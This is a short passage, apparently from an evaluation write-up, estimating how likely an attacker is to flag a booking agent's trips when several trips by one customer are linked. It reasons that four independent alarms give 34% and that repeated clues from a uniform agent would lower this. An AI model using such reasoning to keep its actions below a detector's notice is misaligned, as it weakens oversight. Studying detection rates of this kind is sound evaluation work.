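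Linking trips by the same customer can increase that probability. If four linked trips all raised an alarm and the clues were independent, it would reach 34%. An agent that books every trip in the same way would repeat many of the same clues, so the true figure would probably be lower. To find out how much lower, the developer would have to give the attacker several trips by each customer and score them together.
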